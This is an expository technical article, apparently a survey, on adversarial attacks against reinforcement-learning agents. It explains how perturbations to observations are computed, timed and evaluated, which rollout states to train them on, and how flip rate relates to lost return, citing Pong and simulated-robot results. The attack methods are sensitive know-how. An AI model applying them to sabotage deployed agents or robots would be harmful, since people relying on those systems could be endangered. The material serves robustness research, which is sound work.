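# Choosing the states on which to train and place adversarial attacks on reinforcement-learning agents

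## How agents act and how their observations are attacked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Researchers have used it to build agents that play video games, control robots and help to run power grids. Most of these agents choose their actions with a neural network, and a very small, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can produce a large change in its output. An adversarial attack on a trained agent exploits this weakness. The adversary, a person or a program, alters what the agent observes, which leads the agent to act differently and perform worse.

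The adversary must choose which situations to compute the alteration on and at which moments to apply it. Both choices affect how much harm the attack does, and therefore how robust the agent looks in testing.

### Pong as a Markov decision process

Pong, an early video game modelled on table tennis, is a simple example of how an agent acts and receives rewards. The agent moves a paddle up or down along one edge of the screen and tries to return the ball. It gets a reward of +1 when the opponent misses and −1 when the agent misses, and the first side to reach 21 points wins.

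Researchers model a game like this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward rule, a distribution over starting states and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state, which must contain everything about the past that affects the future. A single frame of Pong doesn't meet this requirement because it doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

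The agent does not necessarily receive the state. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online primer, distinguishes the state, a complete description of the world, from the observation, which may leave things out. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), the Pong agents received the last four screen images in grey, each 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each observation therefore contained 28,224 numbers, and together the four images showed the ball's direction. Papers often write s for both the state and the observation, which does little harm as long as nobody tampers with the observation.

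A policy π is the agent's rule for acting: π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a when it observes s. One run of a policy in its environment, recorded as a sequence of states, observations and actions, is a rollout. The return of a rollout adds up its rewards, usually with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as a point won now. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. When the ball has just left the agent's paddle, Q is nearly the same for up and down, because the agent has time to correct a mistake. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, Q is much higher for the action that returns the ball, because the other action loses the point.

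### An adversary between the game and the agent

The victim is an agent that has finished training, so its network weights stay fixed during the attack. At each step, the environment is in a true state s. The adversary reads the observation and adds a perturbation to it, the victim chooses an action from the altered observation, and the environment moves on from s according to that action. In a ball game, for example, the adversary can make the ball appear in the wrong place but cannot move it. A perturbation that does not change the victim's action has no effect on the rest of the game, as Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*.

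*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalised this setting as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process by giving each state s a set B(s) of states that the adversary may show in its place. The adversary is a function ν that picks a member ν(s) of that set. The victim draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), while the transition rule still uses the true state s. For images, B(s) usually contains every observation that differs from the true one by at most b in each pixel value, where b is the perturbation budget.

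An attack budget can be interpreted only if its units are known. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) applies the budget to raw sensor readings, before the victim rescales them, so each of its environments needs a separate budget.

Two older models are similar to this one. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent also sees less than the whole state, but fixed probabilities determine what it sees, and no adversary chooses the worst case. In a robust Markov decision process, an adversary does choose the worst case, but it does so by changing the transition rule, and the agent still sees the true state. The robust model therefore suits a robot whose joints have more friction than expected, but not one whose camera has been hacked.

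Zhang and colleagues showed that a fixed victim and a fixed adversary together form a single policy, π(a | ν(s)), that can be evaluated like any other. They use a toy environment with three states to show how badly this policy can perform. The best policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. The adversary shows the victim the second state when the true state is the first, and the first state when the true state is either of the others. The victim therefore takes the wrong action in every state and earns no reward. A policy that acts at random does better under this attack because its actions don't depend on what it observes.

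A fixed victim also has a worst possible adversary. In principle, one can find it in the same way as an optimal policy, by repeatedly updating the value of each state, except that each update uses the member of B(s) that leads the victim to the lowest value. The exact calculation is easy with three states but infeasible with 28,224 pixel values, so practical attacks approximate it.

Zhang and colleagues also bounded the damage. The loss in expected return, in whichever state it is largest, is at most

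α × (the largest change in the victim's action probabilities that any allowed perturbation can cause in any state),

where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward and the change is a total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, α comes to about 19,800, while no attack could cost more than 200 in the first place. So the bound is informative only if perturbations can shift the action probabilities by no more than about one percentage point. It also takes the maximum over all states, so a state that the victim never reaches counts as much as one it passes through in every game. Anyone who wants to know how much an attack really costs has to ask which states come up.

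### What the adversary knows and what it wants

In a white-box attack, the adversary has the victim's network, including its weights, and can compute how each output responds to each input. A black-box adversary lacks this access, but it can train a separate policy on the same game, compute perturbations against that policy and use them on the victim. Huang and colleagues tested this common method and found that the perturbations did less damage when the adversary knew less about the victim's training, but still lowered the score substantially in most of the games they tested.

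An attacker's access to the network is separate from its access to states. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes the worst case for the defender, in which the attacker has the victim's policy, its defences and a clean copy of the environment. This attacker can run the victim as often as it likes and record the states it visits. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* starts with only recordings of the task done safely, possibly by a different controller, and has to prepare the attack from the states in those recordings.

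Attacks also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack tries to make the victim do anything other than what it would have done, or to lower its return. A targeted attack tries to make the victim behave in a chosen way, such as always moving its paddle up in Pong. The target can be more complex than a single action. In *RAT* (2024), the adversary perturbs observations so that the victim imitates a second policy, which the attackers have trained on human preferences to behave as they want.

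Many attacks target the victim's next action rather than its return. They are naturally measured by the flip rate, the share of states in which the attack changes the victim's action or produces the one the adversary wants. The flip rate takes little compute to measure, but a high rate doesn't necessarily mean much harm. In Pong, for example, changing an action while the ball is at the far end has almost no effect on the return. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises a similar concern about the maximal action difference attack, which Zhang and colleagues introduced and which still serves as a baseline. That attack pushes the victim's action as far as it can from the original, which can disturb the victim badly but isn't aimed at any particular damage.

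### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest white-box perturbation comes from image classification. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + b · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, θ is the network's weights, y is the correct answer and J is the loss, which grows as the network's output moves away from y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The method keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel by the full budget b in that direction. It needs one forward and one backward pass through the network.

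Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such tiny changes matter because networks behave almost linearly around a given input, and in a linear function many small changes add up. For example, in a weighted sum of the 28,224 pixel values of a Pong observation, with weights of plus or minus 0.01 and b = 0.001, moving every pixel by b in the direction of its weight shifts the sum by about 0.28. If the pixels move up or down at random by the same amount, the changes mostly cancel and the sum typically shifts 168 times less. Random noise of equal size is therefore a poor substitute for an attack, though papers still report it for comparison.

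Huang and colleagues were the first to apply the method to trained policies. A policy has no correct answer y to move away from, so they assumed that the victim plays well and used its preferred action as y. DQN (deep Q-network), one of their three training algorithms, computes a value for each action and always takes the action with the highest value. A small change to the input usually doesn't change that choice, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. They therefore converted the action values into probabilities, but only to compute the perturbation. A targeted attack replaces y with the attacker's desired action and subtracts the sign term instead of adding it.

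They attacked agents on four Atari games, including Pong. In many cases, a limit of 0.001 on the change to each pixel was enough to cut the victim's score by half or more, and DQN agents tended to suffer most. That change is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so it is too small for anyone to see and too small for an adversary who can only alter the 8-bit screen image to make. When they limited the total change instead of the change per pixel, the best perturbation in one Pong position painted a fake ball below the real one, and the victim missed.

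These results date from 2017, and attacks have since improved. The fast gradient sign method was designed to be quick, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses, and taking several smaller steps gives better perturbations but requires more computation. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) lists adversaries that are themselves reinforcement-learning agents, rewarded for the victim's losses. Defences have improved too. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best defences built on diffusion models (generators that learn to remove noise) can weaken budget-limited attacks even when the budget is large.

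### Where the choice of states comes in

The fast gradient sign method computes a new perturbation for every observation. A universal perturbation is a single change, computed in advance, that the adversary adds to every observation. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) found such perturbations for image classifiers. One faint pattern, computed from 10,000 training images, changed the classifier GoogLeNet's answers on 78.9% of images that had not been used to compute it. A pattern computed from only 500 images still changed the answers on more than 30%.

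Such a small sample works partly because it comes from the same source as the images under attack. A classifier's output doesn't affect which image it receives next, whereas an agent's next observation depends on what it has just done. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) noted that when a program learns by imitation, its predictions affect its later inputs, which breaks the usual statistical assumption that inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If a perturbation sends a Pong paddle to the wrong end of the screen, the paddle is still there at the next step. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes perturbations as compounding along a run for this reason.

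The adversary, or the tester who plays that part, therefore chooses states at three points:

- **When computing the attack.** *CIVA* (2026) writes the universal perturbation for agents as the change that maximises the average disturbance over a store of clean observations, so everything depends on what is in the store. Schott and colleagues average over the states that the victim visits, in proportion to its visitation distribution d (how often it is in each), and mention that one can instead use the states it visits under the current version of the attack. A perturbation computed afresh at each step needs no stored sample unless the adversary must first train a network of its own.
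- **When applying it.** The adversary may alter every observation or only some. With a limit on the number of alterations, it has to pick its moments.
- **When scoring it.** Huang and colleagues averaged the victim's return over ten runs. A tester can also measure the flip rate on stored observations, but then the victim never has to live with the consequences of a flipped action.

The states come from rollouts. In a clean rollout, the victim acts without any attack. In an attacked rollout, the adversary alters the victim's observations during the rollout. A random-action rollout draws every action uniformly at random and does not use the victim. In a mixed rollout, each action is uniformly random with probability ε, the exploration rate, and is otherwise chosen by the victim, so ε = 0 gives a clean rollout and ε = 1 gives a random-action rollout.

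## Why the states an agent visits determine the damage

The performance difference lemma implies that the return a victim loses under attack is exactly the sum of contributions from individual states. Each contribution is how often the attacked victim is in that state multiplied by how much worse it acts there. The lemma explains why an adversary would compute a perturbation on the states the victim visits, and it shows the weaknesses of that choice.

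### The visitation distribution

For a policy π and a discount factor γ, the visitation distribution is

d_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s | π),  t = 0, 1, 2, …

where sₜ is the state at step t and the first state comes from the environment's starting distribution. A visit at step t counts with weight γᵗ, which is also the weight that a reward at step t has in the return. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor in front makes the probabilities sum to 1. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple way to draw a state from this distribution: run the policy and, at each step, stop with probability 1 − γ and keep the current state. At γ = 0.99, such a run passes through 100 states on average.

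Discounting gives early states much more weight than later ones. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps of a rollout carry 63% of the weight, and all steps after the first thousand together carry about 0.004%. A game of Pong can run well past a thousand steps. An adversary who wants to lower the final score, in which every point counts the same, should therefore ignore the discount and draw states evenly from whole rollouts.

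### The performance difference lemma

The lemma uses two more quantities. The value V_π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. The advantage A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s) is the change in expected return if the agent takes action a once in state s and then follows π, instead of following π from the start. The advantage averages to zero in every state when the actions are drawn from π.

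Let π be the victim, let π′(a | s) = π(a | ν(s)) be the same victim under attack, and write η for the expected return from the start of a rollout. The lemma, which Kakade and Langford proved, is

η(π′) − η(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A_π(s, a), with s drawn from d_π′ and a from π′.

The states and actions come from the victim under attack, while the advantages belong to the victim without it.

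Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, gives a short derivation, which amounts to switching the attack on one step at a time:

1. Suppose the adversary alters only the observation at the starting state s₀ and then leaves the victim alone. By the definition of the advantage, the expected return changes by the average of A_π(s₀, a₀), where a₀ is the action the victim takes under attack.
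2. Now let the attack continue. Nothing further changes until the next state, s₁, where the attacked victim expects V_π′(s₁) and an undisturbed victim would expect V_π(s₁). The additional change is γ times the average difference between the two.
3. That difference is the original problem again, one step later. Splitting it the same way gives γ times the average of A_π(s₁, a₁), plus γ² times a difference at s₂, and so on. The leftover difference shrinks towards zero because of the growing power of γ.

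The total is the sum over all steps of γᵗ times the average advantage at step t in an attacked rollout. Grouping the terms by state gives the lemma. The version for games of fixed length, which Sun leaves as an exercise, adds up the advantages at each step without a discount. This suits an adversary who cares about the final score.

The three-state environment of Zhang and colleagues provides a check on the lemma. In each state the right action gives a reward of 1 and the wrong action gives 0, so at γ = 0.99 the undisturbed victim has a value of 100 in every state. Suppose the game starts in the first state and the adversary alters the observation only there. The wrong action there leaves the victim in place, so the attacked victim never leaves the first state and receives no reward. All the weight of d_π′ is therefore on the first state. Taking the wrong action once and then playing normally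 yields 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99 instead of 100, so the advantage is −1. The lemma gives a change of 100 × (−1) = −100, which is the victim's entire return.

### The same loss measured on clean states

Swapping the two policies gives a mirrored form of the lemma:

η(π′) − η(π) = −1/(1 − γ) × the average of A_π′(s, a), with s drawn from d_π and a from π.

Now the states come from clean rollouts, but the advantages are those of the attacked victim. Each advantage measures how much the victim would gain by acting normally for one step before the attack resumes. *Dual Approximation Policy Optimization* (2024) gives both forms.

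In the three-state example, a clean rollout leaves the first state after a single step, so d_π gives that state a weight of only 0.01. Acting normally there once escapes the attack for good and gives a return of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 instead of 0. The other two states are not attacked, so acting normally there gains nothing. With a weight of 0.01 and an advantage of 100, the mirrored form therefore gives a loss of 100 × 0.01 × 100 = 100. The original form gives the same loss from a weight of 1 and an advantage of −1.

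An adversary using the original form can estimate the clean advantages once, but needs new rollouts under attack for every perturbation it considers. An adversary using the mirrored form can record clean rollouts once and reuse them, but has to estimate new advantages for every perturbation, because the value of an action depends on what the attack does to the victim afterwards. Either way, the adversary has to run or simulate the attack.

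Clean states and clean advantages are both available before the attack begins, but a loss estimate that combines them ignores the states the attack leads the victim to. In the three-state example, this estimate is 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1, while the true loss is 100.

The shortcut works better when the attack is rare. Kakade and Langford analysed a policy that follows one rule most of the time and another with probability α at each step, which is what results when an adversary tampers with each observation with probability α. Let m be the largest average loss, in any state, from one attacked action. Their bound implies that the shortcut understates the loss per attacked action by at most 2αγm/(1 − γ(1 − α)). At γ = 0.99, this limit is 0.18m if the adversary attacks one step in a thousand, and about m if it attacks one in a hundred.

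A second bound leads to a similar threshold. *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards using Guidance from Offline Demonstration* (2022) restates a result by Achiam and colleagues on how far apart two policies' visitation distributions can be. For a victim that always takes its preferred action, the sum of the absolute differences between d_π and d_π′ is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the flip rate on clean states. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 198. The sum can never exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative once the attack flips more than about 1% of actions. Above that rate, clean states may still be a good substitute for attacked ones, but neither bound guarantees it.

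### The argument for on-policy states

With the lemma in hand, the case for computing an attack on the victim's own states runs as follows:

1. The harm that an attack does is the return that the victim loses.
2. Only states that the victim visits contribute to this loss.
3. A perturbation of limited size cannot do its worst in every state at once, so the adversary has to trade some states against others.
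4. The adversary should therefore compute the perturbation on a sample that weights states as the victim's visits do.

A made-up example shows how much the weighting of states can matter. Perturbation X changes the victim's action in 20% of common states and 90% of rare ones, while perturbation Y changes it in 60% of common states and 10% of rare ones. The adversary tests both on a sample with equal numbers of common and rare states, where X changes 55% of actions and Y changes 35%. But the victim spends 95% of its time in common states, so X would change only 23.5% of its actions and Y would change 57.5%.

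| Perturbation | Flip rate, common states | Flip rate, rare states | Flip rate on the half-and-half sample | Flip rate at the victim's own frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20% | 90% | 55% | 23.5% |
| Y | 60% | 10% | 35% | 57.5% |

The adversary would pick X, although Y flips more than twice as many of the actions the victim actually takes. Y flips more actions than X whenever the victim spends more than two thirds of its time in common states. A sample can rank the two correctly here without matching the victim's frequencies exactly, as long as common states make up more than two thirds of the sample.

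The premise that harm equals lost return also covers adversaries with a particular target. For example, an adversary that wants a paddle to always move up can define its own reward of 1 for each upward move. The lemma applies to that reward too, because its derivation makes no assumption about where rewards come from. The premise is weaker when an average hides what matters, as with a robot that crashes once in ten thousand runs. This is the main reason to look at rare states separately.

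The lemma implies that only visited states contribute, since a state with d_π′(s) = 0 adds nothing to the average. But the attacked victim's visits are the ones that count, and in the three-state example the attack raises the weight of the first state from 1% to 100%. Similarly, X would flip more actions than Y if the attack drove the victim out of the common states for more than a third of the time. Each state's contribution also depends on the advantage, so critical states, where the choice of action strongly affects later reward, deserve more weight than their frequency alone would give them. In the example with X and Y, if a flip in a rare state reduces reward by more than 9.5 times as much as a flip in a common one, X does more harm than Y even at the unattacked victim's visit frequencies.

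An adversary can also be certain of doing some harm without knowing the visitation distribution. If, in every state, the attack leads the victim to an action with a negative clean advantage, every term in the lemma is negative and the return must fall, whichever states the victim visits. The adversary needs the visitation distribution to work out how large the fall is, or which of two perturbations causes the larger one.

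The weakest premise is that the adversary must attack some states less effectively to attack others more effectively. Zhang and colleagues showed that the most damaging adversary for a fixed victim chooses its altered observation separately in each state. Using the full budget in one state does not reduce the budget for the next. An adversary with enough time to compute a separate perturbation at every step therefore does not need a sample of states to decide which ones to prioritize.

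The trade-off does apply to a universal perturbation, because the same 28,224 numbers have to work for every observation in a game of Pong. A milder form of it applies whenever the adversary relies on something it has learned. For example, Zhang and colleagues' robust Sarsa attack computes a new perturbation for each state, but it chooses the direction using a neural network that estimates action values. They trained this network on transitions from the victim's own rollouts. If an adversary trained it on other states, the estimates could be poor in the states the victim visits most, and the perturbations would then push in the wrong direction.

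### The gradient that an adversary follows

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, published in December 2025, gives a formula that makes the role of visits explicit. Suppose that the adversary has adjustable parameters φ, which determine the altered observation ν_φ(s) in each state. The effect on the victim's return of a small change to φ is

∇_φ η(π′) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of Q_π′(s, a) ∇_φ log π(a | ν_φ(s)),

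with states and actions drawn from attacked rollouts. The gradient of log π gives the direction in which φ should move to make action a more likely, and Q_π′ is the return that follows from a while the attack continues. To do harm, the adversary moves φ against this gradient, which makes the actions with high returns less likely. Both the states and the action values belong to the attacked victim here, because the formula compares the current attack with a slightly different attack, whereas the lemma compares it with no attack.

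For a universal perturbation, φ is the perturbation itself. Each state contributes a gradient in its own direction, weighted by how often the attacked victim visits that state. This weighting expresses the trade-off described above mathematically. If the adversary instead has a separate perturbation for each state, only visits to that state contribute to the perturbation's gradient. More frequent visits make the gradient larger but don't change its direction.

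The paper's training algorithm uses only the sign of each estimated gradient entry, as the fast gradient sign method does. The size of the visitation weight therefore does not affect the update, and the adversary can improve its perturbation at any state that appears in the recorded batch. According to the paper, one can find the strongest adversary state by state once the sampling is done, though the sampling still determines which states those are.

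The formula also implies that clean rollouts give the correct gradient for the first step, because the attacked victim and the clean victim are the same until the adversary makes a change. After that, clean rollouts gradually stop matching the attacked victim's behavior. The paper's algorithm avoids this by collecting new attacked rollouts before each round of updates.

Even a correct gradient can lead the adversary to a poor attack, because it carries little information about states that the attacked victim rarely reaches. Kakade and Langford demonstrated this problem for ordinary training in an environment with only two states. Their agent began by spending 20% of its time in the second state. Gradient training initially improved its behaviour in the first state, which made it visit the second less and less, down to about one step in ten million. The agent then learned almost nothing in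 the second state, and its reward stayed flat for a very long time. An adversary that follows its own gradient could get stuck in the same way if its current attack seldom leads the victim to the most damaging states. Kakade and Langford's remedy was to start some runs from a more even spread of states, which deliberately departs from the victim's own distribution.

### Why changed actions and lost return can disagree

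The flip rate counts every changed action equally, whereas in the lemma the loss weights each one by its advantage. The two measures also differ if the tester computes the flip rate on states visited without an attack, because the loss depends on the states visited under attack. In the three-state example, the attack flips the action in only one state, which accounts for 1% of visits without an attack, and the victim loses all its return.

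More often, researchers report the opposite case, in which large changes in behaviour do little damage. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*. When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, the victim can make up for a disturbed action by choosing a neighbouring one. Many tasks also have several good solutions, so pushing the victim off one route to the goal may only put it on another. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and use a simulated four-wheeled robot to illustrate how much it matters where an attack is aimed. When they spread the perturbation evenly over all the robot's sensor readings, the robot strayed a little but still reached its goal. When they concentrated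 the same budget on the readings from in front of the robot, it ran into hazards and never reached the goal.

The experiments by Duan and colleagues also suggest that putting more computation into changing an agent's action doesn't reliably do more damage. They attacked a simulated car in three navigation tasks. In one task, the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, reduced the car's average reward from 26.0 to 23.1. Projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps within the perturbation budget, reduced it only to 24.6 after 50 steps. The order was the same in the other two tasks, although with 100 steps projected gradient descent did as much damage as the one-step attack or more. Both attacks try to move the victim away from one particular action. Duan and colleagues' own attack shifts the whole distribution over actions, including the neighbouring ones that the victim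 might fall back on. It reduced the reward to 20.0, which is clearly lower but still about three quarters of what the car received without an attack.

The clearest evidence comes from comparing attacks that maximise action changes with attacks trained directly on the victim's losses. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* tested both kinds on simulated robots with no special defence. The table shows the average return without an attack, under the maximal action difference attack, and under the stronger of two attacks that use a reinforcement-learning agent as the adversary.

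| Robot | No attack | Maximal action difference | Stronger learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,081 | 1,763 | 79 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,662 | 4,507 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, runs) | 5,048 | 918 | −213 |
| Ant (four legs) | 5,381 | 1,768 | −3,107 |

On Walker2d, changing the actions as much as possible reduced the robot's return by 3%, while the learned attack reduced it by 93% with the same budget. Testing only the first attack would have made the robot look robust. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in 2020. Their maximal action difference attack lowered a Walker2d agent's return from 4,620 to 4,469, while their robust Sarsa attack, which pushes the agent toward low-value actions, lowered it to 914. On HalfCheetah, however, the maximal action difference attack alone removed 82% of the return. How well action changes predict harm therefore depends heavily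 on the task.

The two measures do move together under some conditions. The same 2025 paper proved that if an adversary descends the gradient of the victim's attacked value and alters the action probabilities only slightly, the loss in a state is at least roughly proportional to the change in those probabilities. But that adversary already aims at the return, so the proof doesn't cover an attack that aims only at changing actions.

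A flip rate of zero is a more reliable guide, because the victim loses nothing if no allowed perturbation can change its action in any state it reaches. Zhang and colleagues trained a Pong agent and certified that this condition held in every frame of their test games. They could certify only 47.5% of the actions of their agent for the Atari game Road Runner, yet it scored about 44,700 under attack and 44,600 without one. The certification method is conservative, so some of the uncertified actions may also have been impossible to flip.

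## What on-policy and random-action rollouts cover

An adversary preparing an attack in advance would like to train it on the states the victim will visit under that attack. Rollouts under the attack don't exist yet, so the adversary has to start from others. Clean on-policy rollouts require access to the victim or recordings of it, while random-action rollouts require only a copy of the environment. How well either kind can replace the missing rollouts depends on its coverage, the extent to which it includes enough samples of the states that matter.

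### Two definitions of coverage

Under the simpler definition, a sample covers a target policy if every state the policy can visit can also appear in the sample, meaning that d_sample(s) > 0 whenever d_target(s) > 0. If this condition fails, recording more rollouts of the same kind will not add the missing states. The adversary has no observations from those states on which to compute or test a perturbation, and can only hope that perturbations that work in other states also work there.

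The second definition comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. It asks how much rarer a state can be in the sample than in the target's own visits:

C = the largest value, over all states, of d_target(s) / d_sample(s).

This number is the concentrability coefficient. It equals 1 only if the two distributions are identical, and it is infinite if the target visits a state that cannot appear in the sample.

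The coefficient limits how much worse a result can be on the target than on the sample. No state has more than C times as much weight in the target as in the sample, so the average of any nonnegative quantity in the target is at most C times its average in the sample. If a perturbation fails to change the victim's action in 5% of the sample and C = 4, it fails in at most 20% of the target's visits. The coefficient also limits how much recording the adversary may need. A state that makes up 1% of the target's visits makes up at least 1%/C of the sample, so with C = 1,000 the adversary might have to record a thousand times as many states to get the same number of examples.

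The sample can rank two attacks incorrectly even when the coefficient C is small. In the example of perturbations X and Y, common states make up 50% of the sample and 95% of the victim's visits, so C is only 1.9. X fails to change the action in 45% of the sample, so its failure rate on the victim's states is at most 1.9 × 45% = 85.5%, and the true rate is 76.5%. The same calculation for Y gives an uninformative limit above 100%, although Y is the better attack and fails in only 42.5% of the victim's states.

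Both definitions treat each state separately, so they understate coverage for neural networks. A perturbation that works on one frame of Pong will often work on a similar frame that the adversary never recorded. Exact frames also rarely repeat, so comparing their individual frequencies is of little use. A practical alternative is to train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. If the samples are equally large and a well-calibrated classifier gives odds of three to one that a frame came from the target, frames like it are about three times as common in the target as in the other sample.

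### A corridor in which the victim always steps right

The two definitions can give very different results for the same sample, as a hypothetical corridor shows. Its cells are numbered from 0, with a wall behind cell 0. The agent starts in cell 0 and takes 100 steps, each left or right. A step left from cell 0 bounces off the wall into cell 1. The victim has learned to always step right, so each clean rollout visits every cell once and ends in cell 100.

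A random-action rollout moves back and forth, so its average distance from the wall after n steps is only about √(2n/π), or 8 cells after 100 steps. It reaches cell 30 in about 0.5% of runs and cell 50 in fewer than one run in a million. The table gives the average number of visits to some cells, counting the start as a visit.

| Cell | Visits per clean rollout | Visits per random-action rollout |
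|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ |

Random actions cover the victim's whole path by the first definition, because an agent that acts at random could step right 100 times in a row. They hardly cover it by the second, because the ratio, with every step counted equally, rises to a maximum of 2⁹⁹ (about 6 × 10²⁹) at cell 100. An adversary who recorded 10,000 random-action rollouts, a million steps in all, would expect about 150 visits to cell 30 and would almost certainly have none to cell 50 or beyond.

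Suppose the adversary uses this sample to find a universal perturbation that changes the victim's action only in cells 0 to 15. Its flip rate is about 96% on the random-action sample but 16% on a clean rollout. In this corridor, those 16 cells are enough for an adversary who attacks from the first step, because the victim never gets away from the wall. But if the adversary gains access to the sensors only when the victim is in cell 50, the perturbation changes none of the remaining actions.

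Suppose we add a third action, which opens a door from the current cell into a side room, where the right action leads to the next cell of the corridor. The victim never opens a door, so clean rollouts contain no observations from side rooms, no matter how many rollouts the adversary records. The coefficient of a clean sample is therefore infinite for any attack that makes the victim open even one door.

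This gap can leave most of the damage unmeasured. A perturbation might make the victim open the door in cell 60. If the victim then walks straight out again, it loses one step and finishes in cell 99. If the perturbation also confuses the victim inside the room, it may stay there for the rest of the run and lose 40 cells. The clean rollouts are consistent with both outcomes.

Random actions open many doors, but nearly all of them are close to the wall. They almost never bring the agent to cell 60, so adding random-action rollouts to the clean ones still gives the adversary no states from the room next to that cell. A mixed rollout can reach that room because the victim walks to cell 60 and a single random action then opens the door.

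In Pong, similarly, a paddle that moves at random loses almost every point, so random-action samples consist mostly of serves and misses, with few long rallies and little late, skilled play. A strong victim plays long rallies but rarely leaves its paddle at the wrong end when the ball arrives, so clean samples include few states that follow a mistake.

The first gap is more serious in some environments than in others. Random actions cover more states where episodes start in many different positions, or where an agent can get far without skill, than in the corridor, where every step of progress requires the right action. For some simulated robots, models trained only on random actions have been good enough to plan effective gaits.

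### Why a model of the environment needs wider data

In some attacks, the adversary plans ahead by training a dynamics model f(s, a), which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The adversary then searches for a perturbation that makes the victim take an action with a bad predicted outcome. Computing the perturbation requires only states that the victim reaches, but fitting the model also requires actions that the victim would not normally take, because the search depends on predicting what would follow them.

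In the corridor without doors, clean rollouts contain only steps to the right, so the model "next cell = current cell + 1" fits every recorded transition perfectly while ignoring the action. The attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* would fail with such a model. The attack's gradient is a product of three factors: how the action responds to the observation, how the predicted next observation responds to the action, and how a danger score responds to that prediction. A model that ignores the action makes the middle factor zero, so the whole gradient is zero and the adversary can't tell which way to change the observation.

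Random-action rollouts contain steps in both directions, so a model trained on them can learn that, away from the wall, a step right adds one to the cell number and a step left subtracts one. This rule also holds in cell 60. A sample with no late states can therefore produce a better dynamics model than one that contains every state the victim visits, as long as the environment works the same way throughout.

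The adversary can use such data because the transition rule P(s′ | s, a) does not depend on who chose the action. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation* (2025) makes the same point about offline reinforcement learning, where a dynamics model can learn from any policy's recordings if they cover the states and actions reasonably well. Coverage for a model therefore concerns state-action pairs. If the victim always takes the same action in a given state, its clean rollouts contain no data on other actions in that state.

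*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested how narrow data affects agents that plan with a learned model. The training sets had 10 to 2,500 points, with different limits on how far the points could lie from the best trajectory. Planning got worse when the points lay too close to that trajectory. According to the paper, a model trained on such points isn't robust enough for a planner that tries randomly sampled actions. An adversary searching for harmful actions also has to leave the best trajectory, so it should run into the same problem, though the experiment did not involve attacks on observations.

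The paper also showed that accuracy on on-policy data is a poor test of a model. It searched for a small change to the model's parameters that would make the planner perform badly without making the model's predictions look worse. This change reduced the planner's reward from 176 to 98, while the model's fit to the on-policy validation data improved slightly. An adversary who checks a dynamics model only on clean rollouts could likewise approve one that is wrong about the actions that matter to the attack.

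Several methods combine the victim's progress with unusual actions. In the corridor with doors, they differ mainly in whether they include wrong actions late in the run.

| Rollouts recorded | Late states | Wrong actions | Wrong actions in late states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | No | No |
| Random-action | Almost never | Yes | Almost never |
| Clean and random-action, recorded separately | Yes | Yes | Almost never |
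| Victim's actions with occasional changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How published attacks collected their data

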